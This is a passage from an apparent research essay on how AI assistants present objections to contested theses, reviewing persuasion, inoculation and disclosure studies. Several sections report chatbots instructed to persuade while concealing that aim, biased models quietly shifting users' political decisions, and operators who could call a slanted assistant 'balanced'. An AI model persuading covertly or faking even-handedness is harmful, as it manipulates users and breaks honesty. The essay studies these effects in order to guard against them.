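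Ekşi had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, play both the users and their partners. The simulated users were young adults with varied levels of education, confidence and trust in AI. Each rated its agreement with the statement on a seven-point scale before and after five exchanges. In the 155 usable conversations, average agreement fell by 0.42 points with the steelman partner, but rose by 1.06 with the Socratic partner and 1.37 with the neutral one.

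Ekşi suggests that an adversarial partner may provoke resistance instead of persuading. The scores can't show whether this happened, because they record movement for or against the statement, while the steelman partner was supposed to oppose whichever side the simulated user took. A fall in the score could mean that users who agreed with the statement were persuaded or that users who disagreed became more opposed to it. In their written comments, 31 of the 43 simulated users who answered after meeting the steelman partner favoured systemic change over individual action, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

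The neutral partner's result is more interesting for balance safeguards because it was told to take no side, yet produced the largest average shift. Trust ratings ranged only from 4.10 to 4.18 out of 5 across the partners, so they did not indicate which one had moved opinions most. But language models playing people tend to be agreeable and give similar answers, and Ekşi presents the work as a pilot for a study with human participants. The result is a reason to run that study, but it is not evidence of how people react. A direct test of this section's problem would show human readers weak and strong wordings of the same objection, each with and without the promise that it is the strongest.

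### Getting the wording right

An instruction to state an objection strongly is more useful if it specifies what the objection should contain. Otherwise the model has to decide what strength means, and may only add emphatic adjectives. The model should describe a concrete case, identify the step in the argument that the objection disputes, and state what a reader would have to accept to reject the objection. For the Repugnant Conclusion, the case compares a population of people with very good lives to a much larger one whose lives are barely good. The disputed step is the claim that more of a good thing always makes the world better. Someone who rejects the objection has to accept that the world of barely good lives is better.

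A full-strength objection can be short. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues studied what listeners conclude when a speaker gives more reasons for an action than seem necessary. Listeners inferred that the speaker had expected disagreement. This seemed to make the reasons somewhat less effective, though the researchers want further experiments before drawing a firm conclusion about that effect. If an assistant supports one clear objection with five minor considerations, readers might similarly wonder what is wrong with the objection.

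An assistant can also strengthen an objection too much. Aikin and Casey use "iron man" for an argument improved beyond what it deserves. If an assistant rebuilt objection C until it sounded as serious as A, readers would lose confidence in the total view for a poor reason. The assistant should state the objection as its best defenders put it. A designer can check this by asking a philosopher who accepts the objection whether they would be content to have the paragraph represent their view.

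Users can spot some signs of a weakened objection without expert help. One is uneven hedging, as when the assistant writes that a good life "makes the world better" but that the resulting problem "might strike some people as counterintuitive". Another is when the assistant describes how critics feel but never explains why. A user who notices either sign can ask the assistant to rewrite the objection as a committed critic would. If the new version is much more troubling, the original was too weak.

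Until a developer has tested whether its assistant reliably finds the best objection to a thesis, the assistant should call what it offers "one objection", not "the strongest objection", and say that there are others. If the objection is weak, readers then have less reason to conclude that the thesis has survived its critics' best arguments.

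## Answering the objection and having the last word

An assistant can choose the Repugnant Conclusion as its objection to the total view, state it at full strength, and then undo most of its effect by adding, "Defenders answer that human intuition copes badly with enormous numbers." A reader who accepts this ten-word reply goes back to the total view believing that the objection has failed.

In the earlier example, a reader starts 80% confident in the total view, and objection A has a strength of 6. A reply removes some of that strength, and a critic's answer to the reply restores some of it. The figures below are invented, like the earlier ones.

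| What follows objection A | Strength that A keeps | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 40% |
| A reply the reader finds partly convincing | 2 | 67% |
| The same reply, then a critic's answer to it | 4 | 50% |
| A reply the reader finds fully convincing | 1 | 80% |

All four answers contain the same objection in the same words. An auditor who checked only which objection appeared and how well the assistant stated it would score them equally.

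### Mentioning an objection and refuting it

Persuasion researchers call a message one-sided if it ignores opposing arguments and two-sided if it mentions them. A two-sided message is refutational if it also answers those arguments and non-refutational if it doesn't. In *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe summarised his 1999 meta-analysis of experiments comparing these forms. Refutational messages persuaded people more than one-sided ones did across 42 studies (average correlation 0.08), while non-refutational messages persuaded people less than one-sided ones did across 65 studies (average correlation −0.05).

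Both effects are small. If you picked one reader of each message at random, the reader of the refutational message would be more persuaded than the reader of the one-sided message about 55% of the time. For the non-refutational message, the figure would be about 47%.

Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis found the same pattern. Allen and others had tested it directly in *Testing a Model of Message Sidedness*, using 17 messages. Refutational messages again persuaded people most and non-refutational messages least. Advertising is a partial exception, because a seller who admits a drawback can gain credibility and customers without refuting anything.

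Refutation probably helps because some readers will think of the objection anyway. A reader of a one-sided case for the total view may wonder about a vast, barely happy population and find no answer, whereas a refutational message addresses that doubt. Answering critics can also make a writer seem fair.

These results show that, on average, raising an objection and then answering it persuades people more than a one-sided argument does. A designer who uses this form as a balance safeguard, to keep users from being swayed, may therefore make the assistant more persuasive. Leaving the objection unanswered reduces persuasion a little, but many models and human writers would consider the response unfinished.

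We can infer little about any particular answer from the averages. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviews 30 such choices across 1,149 studies. Of these, 107 studies with 20,111 participants compared two-sided with one-sided messages, and their average correlation was −0.002. This is consistent with the earlier figures because the 107 studies include both refutational and non-refutational messages, whose effects nearly cancel out.

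The spread of effects is more troubling. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the effects of 95% of similar future studies should fall. It ran from −0.277 to 0.273, so mentioning the other side could help or hurt by more than half a standard deviation. Mixing the two forms accounts for some of this variation, but looking at a single condition, such as one type of message or audience, seldom gave a dependable direction. Of the 93 averages they calculated this way, 90 had prediction intervals that included effects in both directions.

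A designer therefore can't assume that a given rebuttal will strengthen a given thesis, and has to test it. The average effect still matters for a widely used assistant because, as O'Keefe and Hoeken note, small effects can have serious consequences at scale. But they also suspect that published averages exaggerate the true effects.

### Whether the last word wins

The evidence doesn't show that the final text in an answer has a natural advantage, so designers can't assume that changing the order will balance the answer. In Koehler's experiment with economists' comments, the first comment had the advantage on one measure.

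*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026), published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, reports three experiments with 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. Most read two texts. One described individual studies that favoured homeopathy, and the other explained that the evidence as a whole shows it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, participants also rated, after each text, how trustworthy the science on homeopathy was.

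People who read the favourable studies first and the consensus last were more likely to say afterwards that homeopathy doesn't work than people who read them in the reverse order, by 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the second. This apparent advantage of the last word may depend on the ratings, which the researchers left out for some participants in the third experiment. Order made no significant difference for those participants, while the consensus-last order was ahead by 18 points among those who saw the ratings.

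The researchers attribute this to people's desire to be consistent. Believers who have just read some favourable studies tend to call the science trustworthy, and then find it harder to dismiss when it contradicts homeopathy. Those who read the consensus first can call the science untrustworthy from the start.

An assistant could produce the same effect by accident. If it presents an objection, asks "Does that seem like a reasonable way to think about it?" and then uses the user's answer in its reply, the question may affect the outcome more than the order does. Designers often add questions like this to make conversations more engaging, and few would consider them part of a balance safeguard.

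One group in the third experiment read only about the consensus. Its members changed their minds most often, and three of the four two-sided versions did significantly worse. So mentioning the other side's evidence mostly reduced persuasion here, even though the consensus text gave readers a reason to discount that evidence. Given O'Keefe and Hoeken's wide intervals, results this far from the average are to be expected.

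### How a refuted objection protects a belief

Rebuttals can also affect how people respond to arguments they meet later. The psychologist William McGuire compared this effect, which psychologists call inoculation, to vaccination. People seldom hear anyone challenge the beliefs they take for granted, so they have no practice in defending them. Hearing a weakened attack on such a belief, together with its refutation, should prepare them for stronger attacks.

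McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested the idea on 168 students at the University of Illinois. He used four health beliefs that students then accepted almost without question, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. The students thought the study was a test of analytic thinking, in which they underlined the main point of each paragraph.

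A refutational passage mentioned two arguments against the belief and refuted them in detail. A supportive passage gave two reasons for the belief. An attack presented two arguments against it, backed by supposedly factual evidence. Some attacks used the arguments that the student had already seen refuted, and others used new ones. Afterwards, the students marked how far they agreed with each belief on a scale from 1 to 15. The average was 12.44 when they had read nothing about the belief and 9.94 when they had read only an attack. Reading a defence before the attack gave these averages:

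| Defence | After an attack with the refuted arguments | After an attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive passage | (not applicable) | 10.54 |
| Refutational passage | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both passages | 11.51 | 11.25 |

A refutation alone gave almost complete protection against the arguments it covered and none against new ones. The two passages together gave good protection against both. An assistant produces much the same combination when it argues for a thesis, raises an objection and answers it.

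Before any attack on their beliefs, students who had read only a refutation believed no more strongly than students who had read nothing. The refutation protected their beliefs only when the attack came. Researchers who measure users' beliefs straight after an AI answer could therefore conclude that a rebuttal had no effect, when it had made those users harder to persuade later.

A later meta-analysis of inoculation research confirmed that inoculation protects beliefs better than supporting arguments or no message. On average, it worked equally well against arguments it had already refuted and new ones. McGuire's result for new arguments may have been unusual because his attacks came immediately. He found protection in two other experiments with a gap of two days or a week, and he suspected that people need time to think of their own supporting reasons. The meta-analysis didn't support this,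 since people resisted immediate and moderately delayed attacks to a similar degree, and their resistance weakened after about two weeks. It also found no significant increase in resistance when people felt their belief was more threatened, although McGuire's explanation depends on a sense of threat.

McGuire warned against applying his results to beliefs that people already know to be controversial. Someone who has heard the total view attacked has more reason to look for supporting arguments, and may not need a refutation to prompt the search. Someone who has just learned of the view doesn't fit his theory neatly either, because they have no long-held belief to protect, but like his students, they have never heard the objections.

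This newcomer might read the feeble wording of objection A from the previous section, followed by the reply about enormous numbers. If a friend describes the Repugnant Conclusion properly a month later, the newcomer may recognise the topic, remember that there was an answer and stop listening, even though it answered a much weaker argument. Inoculation research makes this plausible, but the newcomer's resistance to the argument may have faded by then.

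Inoculation works whether or not the belief is true. McGuire told his students at the end that he had prepared the passages as propaganda, without necessarily respecting the evidence. One belief he protected was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend. Inoculation can help people resist misinformation when a claim is well established, but on an open philosophical question it helps whichever view the assistant defended first.

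### Becoming surer by resisting an attack

A person can keep the same opinion and become more certain of it. Tormala and Petty (2002), in *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger*, asked people to argue against a message that opposed their views. Those who resisted became more certain of their original opinions, but only if they thought the message was strong. This makes sense as an inference, because a view gains some support from surviving a serious attack but not a feeble one.

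A label can be enough to make a counterargument seem strong. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) describes an experiment with 241 students who favoured drug testing for people on welfare. They all read the same three arguments against testing. The researchers told half of them that these were the strongest arguments and the other half that they were the weakest.

After writing down their thoughts, the students received a fake computer analysis of them. Some were told that they had refuted the message very well. In this group, certainty averaged 7.0 on a nine-point scale if the label had been "strongest" and 6.12 if it had been "weakest", a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. The label did not significantly affect their opinions of drug testing. It also made no significant difference among students who were told instead that their thoughts supported their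 own view. A second experiment, with 287 people and another topic, gave similar results.

In other experiments, resisting an attack on their view made people more certain of it mainly when the attack came from an expert source and they thought carefully about it. An assistant can meet the first condition by attributing an objection to a famous philosopher.

Inoculation requires an attack weak enough for the reader to see it fail, but the reader's certainty grows when the attack seems strong. An assistant can meet both conditions by announcing "the strongest objection", stating it weakly and refuting it. This gives the reader a misleading reason for confidence that is especially hard to correct, because they think they have already considered the best case against their view.

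The effect is less clear when the assistant does all the refuting. In the certainty experiments, people argued back themselves, or at least believed they had. Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion*, had participants listen to a persuasive message and then copy out prepared statements. Copying counterarguments did not make them more resistant to the message, perhaps because it kept them from coming up with their own. McGuire's students, however, did gain resistance from refutations he had written for them. A user who reads a ready-made rebuttal may therefore become harder to persuade without becoming more certain.

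Asking users to answer the objection themselves can also steer them. Derek Rucker and Richard Petty reported in 2004 that people who try to refute a message and fail can become more certain of the opinion it gave them than people who never tried. If an assistant invites a newcomer to refute the Repugnant Conclusion, the newcomer will probably fail, since professional philosophers still disagree about how to do it. The newcomer might then reject the total view with more confidence than the state of the debate justifies.

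### When an objection needs a reply

Some objections have good answers, so an assistant that responds to these findings by never rebutting objections would also mislead its users. For example, if the assistant doesn't answer Objection C, that wellbeing is hard to measure, a reader may reject the total view in favour of the average view, which needs the same measurements.

Many theorists of argument hold that anyone who defends a claim has a duty to answer objections to it. By this standard, mentioning an objection and moving on looks more like evasion than fairness. O'Keefe found that refutation is usually persuasive as well, which pleased him because it means people can argue responsibly without losing influence. But a balance safeguard is meant to limit the assistant's influence, so the same finding is a concern there. Whether the extra persuasion is welcome depends on the quality of the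 reply.

Bad arguments can also keep some of their influence after a good reply. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found that correcting misinformation had large effects, of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, but that the misinformation still influenced people by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. It persisted more strongly when people had come up with reasons in its favour. False factual claims differ from philosophical objections, but the result is a reason not to ask a user to build up a confused objection before explaining the confusion.

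A designer can tell the two kinds of case apart by asking whether people who raise an objection accept the reply to it. People who think measurement problems refute the total view will usually concede, once they see the point, that the same problems affect its rivals, so an assistant can give that reply as a correction. Critics who raise the Repugnant Conclusion have known the reply about enormous numbers for decades and remain unconvinced, so an assistant should present that reply as one side's view.

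### Ways to end the exchange

Ending on the objection is the simplest way to stop the assistant from cancelling it. Researchers have tested versions of this with AI. Si and colleagues' paired explanations and the devil's advocate experiments both left users to weigh the AI's objections themselves. These studies had right answers to measure against, and they didn't compare unanswered objections with answered ones. For a philosophical thesis, ending on the objection seems reasonable if the objection is good and still in dispute. As a general rule, it favours critics, because even a confused objection gets the last word.

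The assistant can instead use someone else's reply, for example by quoting a philosopher who defends the total view. The reader can then see whose opinion it is and look up the rest of the argument. But quoting may also make the reply more persuasive, since O'Keefe found across 13 studies that messages naming their sources were slightly more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.07. The assistant also still chooses whom to quote. No one appears to have tested whether quoting others limits the effect of an AI's rebuttal.

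An AI system could also offer the reply and give it only on request, for example by saying "Defenders have an answer to this, which I can explain." *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (2022) comes closest to testing this. The researchers wrote rebuttals to the most common arguments against genetically modified organisms. Some participants saw the full list at once, while others used a chatbot to select the rebuttals they cared about. Both groups became much more favourable to the organisms than a control group did, and there was no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the list.

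Letting users choose which rebuttals to read therefore doesn't seem to reduce the persuasive effect much, at least when they are in a study and expecting to read something. The chatbot used prepared text, and no group saw the objections without rebuttals, so the experiment can't show what happens to users who never ask. In ordinary use, people who already like the thesis may be the most eager to ask for its defence, though those who don't ask will at least know that a reply exists.

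The assistant can also give the reply and state its weaknesses. For objection A, it might write:

> Defenders reply that people have poor intuitions about enormous numbers, so our dislike of this result proves little. Critics answer that the total view rests on intuition too, since it assumes that more of a good thing is always better, even in enormous numbers. Philosophers still disagree about which intuition to give up.

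This adds about fifty words and shows the reader where the argument currently stands. It also makes the objection harder to treat as refuted, which should weaken any inoculation effect. That prediction comes from research on human-written messages, because this option also appears to be untested with AI.

Defenders also have an answer to the critics' answer, so the assistant still has to decide where to stop. A workable rule is to stop at the first step that informed people dispute and say what they dispute, so that neither side gets the last word. For contested objections, this seems the best of the four options when there is room. Under a tight word limit, the assistant can reasonably leave the objection standing and offer the reply on request. When critics accept the reply, the assistant should give it.

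The failure is easiest to see across several answers. If the assistant answers every objection to the thesis it is defending but never gives a critic's response, it is probably refuting by habit. If it defends the total view with a final rebuttal for one user and a person-affecting view in the same way for another, it is helping whichever side it started with. To check a single answer, a user can ask how a well-informed critic would respond to the assistant's final rebuttal. If the response is substantial, the assistant stopped at a point that suited the thesis.

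To measure the effect, developers can show similar groups of readers the same objection with and without a reply, and record what the readers believe and how certain they are. A week later, the developers should show both groups the objection as a committed critic would put it and see which group is still willing to change its mind.

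## How looking even-handed adds to persuasion

An assistant can make an answer look fairer without changing its arguments. Suppose it defends the total view, then raises and answers the objection that wellbeing is hard to measure. If it adds the opening "To be fair to both sides" and the headings "The case for" and "The case against", readers get the same arguments, along with the impression that someone has weighed them.

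This impression is perceived even-handedness. Researchers measure it by asking users how fair an answer seemed, whereas measuring actual even-handedness means examining the answers themselves. The answer above seems balanced but isn't. A fair answer can also seem biased. If an assistant says flatly that the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, a defender of the view may find it hostile, although nearly everyone in the debate accepts the point.

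### The same information in a two-sided frame

The marketing researcher Derek Rucker noticed when shopping online that some websites sorted each customer's comments into pros and cons, while others mixed them together. He wondered whether the layout alone affected shoppers. Kellogg Insight's *What’s in a Message Frame?* (2009) describes the five experiments that he, Richard Petty and Pablo Briñol published on the question in 2008.

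In several of the experiments, participants read a description of a product, such as a cordless telephone, a bike or a pain reliever. Everyone got substantively the same information, but one version made it clear that its source had considered both good and bad points. Participants then rated how much they liked the product and how certain they were that their opinion was correct.

The two-sided frame made people more certain without changing how much they liked the product. In one experiment, it also made them more willing to buy it. Measuring only how much people liked the product would have missed both effects.

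Rucker and his colleagues think the frame works because people who see that a source has considered the drawbacks worry less that some are missing. If the source lists only a few minor drawbacks, or none, they infer that few others exist. They then feel better informed, which makes them more certain. Without the frame, people tend to suspect that there are drawbacks they haven't heard about.

The buyer in Milgrom's model is protected by suspicion, because he assumes that anything missing is bad news. A frame that makes the buyer less suspicious also removes that protection. Putting Objection C, which covers a few minor drawbacks, under the heading "The case against" could have this effect. A newcomer who might have wondered what critics of the total view say could take the list to be complete, even if the assistant never claims to have found the strongest objection.

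Trusting a source more because it lists drawbacks is sensible when the source has looked for them. A customer who fills in a box marked "cons" has probably at least tried to think of some. A language model can write the heading without looking for drawbacks, and an operator can require the heading in every answer, so the heading is much weaker evidence of a search.

Philosophical theses differ from toothpaste in that a reader can judge an objection to a thesis on its merits. Some readers who see a single thin point under "The case against" will conclude that the assistant made little effort. The experiments also kept the information constant, unlike the research on two-sided messages in the previous section, so they measure the effect of the frame rather than the effect of adding an objection.

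### What happens when an AI loses its neutral image

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested the effect of damaging an AI's reputation for neutrality. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief for three rounds with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

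Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read this, learned of links between that party and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him beside one of the party's leading politicians. A control group saw a blank screen. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured agreement with the mistaken belief on a scale from 0 to 4.

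| Notice before the conversation | Average fall in agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus Altman's links to that party | 0.86 |

The stronger notice cut persuasion by 28% and reduced the share of people who gave up the belief completely from 34.4% to 22.1%. In the transcripts, people who had read the stronger notice wrote more and argued back more, which may help explain why they were persuaded less. There was little sign that they had simply stopped engaging.

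This experiment tested the effect of removing perceived neutrality, not of adding balance or the appearance of it. Going from 0.86 to 1.20 would be a 40% rise, but putting the word "balanced" at the top of an answer is unlikely to produce it. Most people in the control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, so they may already have been treating it as roughly neutral. Besides removing neutrality, the notices associated ChatGPT with a political opponent, and people resist opponents partly out of loyalty to their own side.

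A fourth group read a notice closer to a balance label. It said that AI systems aim to give balanced responses but may still show some bias, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not as the final word on contested issues. The notice made no measurable difference. Its reassurance and its caution may have cancelled out, or participants may have ignored it.

A balanced design can also win trust without changing many minds. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 participants discussed whether economic growth helps environmental protection. One chatbot answered each of the user's points with an argument for it and an argument against it. The others always agreed or always disagreed.

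| Chatbot | Average trust (out of 7) | Users who changed their stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% |
| Always agreed | 5.17 | 33% |
| Always disagreed | 4.56 | 59% |

The chatbot that users trusted least moved the most people. But the balanced chatbot had no position to argue for, so we can't infer from its 31% how far a trusted chatbot that favored one side would move people. The trust questions also covered whether the advice seemed objective, and a chatbot that gives both sides will score well on that. The disagreeing chatbot was trusted less partly because of its design. It had to oppose the user, so it switched sides whenever the user did, and two participants complained that it was inconsistent.

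### Leans that users noticed, and leans they didn't

We might expect users who notice a model's political bias to discount it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect among 299 Democrats and Republicans, who talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without being told that it might be biased.

In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four public services. They showed the model their plan, discussed it and then revised it. Democrats who had talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who had talked to the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Both groups moved towards the model's politics and away from what their own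 party usually favours.

In another task, people gave their opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to leave. The results were less consistent here, and five of the eight comparisons against the neutral model were statistically significant. The liberal model did no better than the neutral one at raising support for policies that liberals usually favour, because the neutral model had also moved people in both parties in that direction. The neutral model had declined to take a position on 76% of the items in a political questionnaire, so a model can refuse to take sides on a test and still shift opinions in conversation. Some of that shift, though, may reflect what people learned about an unfamiliar policy.

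Of the participants who used a biased model, 54% said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that these people's opinions had shifted less than the others'. This is only weak evidence that noticing bias doesn't help, because the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference and the researchers could only compare people who happened to notice with people who didn't. Bias may be hard to notice because the biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, so a user looking for loaded language would have found little. The models differed mainly in what they emphasised, with the conservative model focusing on safety and the liberal one on fairness.

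Search engines provide a similar case. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* recounts an earlier experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans saw search results that favoured one candidate. Only 8.6% noticed the bias, and for unclear reasons they moved further towards that candidate, on average, than those who hadn't noticed it.

A chatbot can also favour one side without saying so. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people discussed American defence spending with a chatbot that quietly favoured more spending, quietly favoured less, or was neutral. On an eight-point scale, support for spending rose by 0.18 with the first chatbot but fell by 0.44 with the second and by 0.25 with the neutral one.

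Only the chatbot that favoured more spending differed significantly from the neutral chatbot. Wise and colleagues present the study as a test of framing alone, since every chatbot was meant to give the same accurate facts. But the instructions also told the two leaning chatbots to persuade the user, so framing may not explain the whole effect. The neutral chatbot's result also shows that measuring steering by comparing opinions before and after a conversation can mislead. Without that group, more than half of the fall in support would have seemed to come from the chatbot that argued for cuts.

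### Saying what an AI is and saying what it is for

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how much this protects people. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which earlier participants had been fairly easy to persuade. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

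Some participants saw no label, and some saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. Others saw that notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" | 13.1 points |
| "AI-generated" and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

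The AI label made no meaningful difference, although 97.8% of participants recalled it correctly. Nearly everyone knew without it, since 98% to 99% of those who saw no label also said they had been talking to an AI. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose cut the shift roughly in half. People who had read the instructions found the conversation more manipulative and reported arguing back more, though they stayed in it slightly longer than the control group. Because the disclosure combined the aim, the method and the concealment, the experiment can't show which of these made people wary.

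In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced persuasion by 48% across two experiments. Adding which position the model would argue for made no significant difference. The warning didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI generally, which suggests that they applied it to the specific conversation.

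This warning resembles the notice about imperfect balance that had no effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. But that notice described bias as left over from an honest attempt at balance, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning raised the possibility of a motive. This difference may explain the results, since people may forgive unintended bias more readily than deliberate bias. That is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in their topics and in much else.

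Warnings also reduce the influence of biased search results. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) found that biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 39.0%. An alert about the bias reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert to 13.8%.

Warnings protect people, but noticing a lean on their own doesn't appear to. This may be because a warning comes from outside the conversation and can arrive before the user has accepted anything. Someone who notices a lean unaided may notice it late, or may notice it because the argument made such an impression. The evidence for warnings is also much stronger, because researchers randomly assigned who received them.

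A label reading "balanced" is more like the disclosure of purpose than the AI label, because it describes what the system is meant to do. If disclosures work by giving people new information, the label should have little effect on users who already presume that the assistant is neutral, as some probably do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants volunteered that the AI's answers were objective or free from bias, and one praised it for not immediately siding with the person asking. The label might have more effect on wary users, who could become less careful even though they are the most likely to notice a bias. None of these experiments tested such a label.

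An operator's claim that its assistant is "balanced" is also less credible than an admission that it is "designed to persuade you". Operators lose influence by admitting to persuasion, so they have little reason to admit it falsely. But every operator has a reason to call its assistant balanced, including one that has told the assistant to raise only objection C. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a statement of purpose can mislead if the operator misstates the purpose, and they argue that such statements should be binding and open to audit.

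### From a fair appearance to acceptance

These findings suggest how a small lean could have a large effect. When an answer looks fair, readers may check it less closely and accept a claim or an omission they would otherwise have caught.

There is good evidence that a little opposing material can hide bias, though it comes from videos. Epstein and Flores (2024), in *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, built an imitation of YouTube that showed American voters videos about two candidates in an Australian election. When the list ran from videos favouring one candidate to videos favouring the other, 33.0% of participants mentioned bias afterwards. In another experiment, the researchers moved two of the opponent's videos up to second and third place, and only 14.6% mentioned bias. An assistant that includes one objection in a long defence of a position is doing something similar.

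Older research on human sources supports the idea that looking fair reduces scrutiny. *Source Attributions and Persuasion* (Priester and Petty, 1995) reports three experiments in which people low in "need for cognition", meaning that they don't much enjoy effortful thinking, examined a message less carefully when they took its source to be honest. People high in need for cognition scrutinised the message just as closely whoever it came from. Users who ask an assistant about population ethics for pleasure may well belong to this second group, but a student who asks because an essay is due may not.

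An assistant that objects to its own thesis might also seem trustworthy because the objection is unexpected. Earlier studies found that people trust a source more, and scrutinise it less, when it takes a surprising position. But Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, suggest that this happens only when the source goes against its own interest. An assistant gives up nothing obvious by criticising the total view, so the effect may not apply.

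Less scrutiny doesn't always lead to more acceptance, because readers who skim an argument may miss its strengths as well as its flaws. A fair appearance should therefore help weak arguments most. The AI experiments are consistent with a link between scrutiny and acceptance but don't establish it. People who learned of a bias or a persuasive purpose argued back more and changed their opinions less, but the researchers didn't show that arguing back caused the smaller change. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about arguing back only after they had measured opinions.

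Epstein and Flores come closest to testing the whole chain. The number of participants who preferred the favoured candidate rose by 51.5% with the plainly slanted list and by 65.6% with the disguised one. These figures come from separate experiments with different participants, so they don't establish that the disguise made the slant more persuasive. The average shift on an 11-point scale of voting preference was almost identical, at 1.95 points with the plain list and 1.97 with the disguised one. It is safer to conclude that the disguise hid the slant from many viewers without reducing its influence. The researchers didn't measure how critically people watched.

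No one appears to have tested the full chain, from fair-looking headings to persuasion, with AI answers. An experiment could give every reader the same defence of the total view, with a planted error such as the claim that rival theories don't need to measure wellbeing. Half the readers, chosen at random, would also see the fair-looking headings. The researchers would record how fair the answer seemed, who spotted the error, what readers believed and how certain they were. If the headings made the answer seem fairer and the error harder to spot, and readers ended up more favourable to the total view, the results would directly support the full chain.

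### When trust in a fair source is justified

A defender of balance safeguards can fairly reply that people ought to trust a source that is fair. Nobody has time to check every argument, so it makes sense to check a source less if it represents both sides well. Misplaced distrust also does harm. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the notices left more people holding beliefs that most economists reject, even though ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful. Orchinik and Rand would like future warnings to help people resist manipulation without also resisting accurate information.

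The reply holds for trust that responds to how fair the source actually is, but not for trust that responds to headings and tone, which a slanted assistant can produce as well as a fair one. People usually tell good sources from bad ones by their record, but even that can mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a history of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human advisers. The advantage of arguing for the truth, however, was clearest for the humans. An AI that has earned trust by being useful may therefore be able to persuade people of a false claim.

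In philosophy, an assistant's fairness is easier to check than how often its conclusions are true. Someone who knows the free will debate well can ask the assistant about it, see whether it presents the side they reject fairly, and use the result to decide how far to trust its account of population ethics. This test is better evidence than any label, although an assistant may handle a famous debate more fairly than an obscure one.

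### Keeping the appearance in line with the content

The simplest precaution is to replace claims of fairness with descriptions that a reader can check. For example, "This answer defends the total view and discusses one objection" doesn't imply a search for the best objections, as "a balanced look at the total view" does. If an operator has told the assistant to favour a position, the answer should disclose that, since disclosure had large effects in the experiments that tested it.

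In Andrew Hall's research, users gave higher ratings to answers that seemed neutral. Developers who train a model on user ratings may therefore end up with one that only sounds fairer. One sign of this is that users' fairness ratings rise with each new version while the objections in its answers stay just as weak.

A user can roughly check whether an answer is balanced by reading it without the headings and phrases such as "to be fair". Without them, the answer at the start of this section contains only a defence of the total view and one minor objection with a reply.

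<!-- Editor: the 2,500-participant trials on overcredited neutral assistants (S10) are left out. The researcher's tool barred what seemed to be that study's full text while opening other pages on the same site, so the bar may cover the study itself. If it does not, the study belongs after the Song et al. table. -->

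## Fitting the objections to the user

An assistant may know something about a user from a stored profile, earlier conversations or the wording of the question. It can use this knowledge to choose objections the user will take seriously or ones the user will easily dismiss.

Suppose Ines and Paul both ask about the total view. Ines likes it and already distrusts intuitions about enormous numbers, so objection A, the Repugnant Conclusion, hardly troubles her. But she has never asked who benefits when a happy person comes into existence, so objection B would make her think. Paul doubts that we owe future people anything, and he would recognize his doubt in B. Objection C doesn't persuade him, because he runs hospital surveys that measure wellbeing every day.

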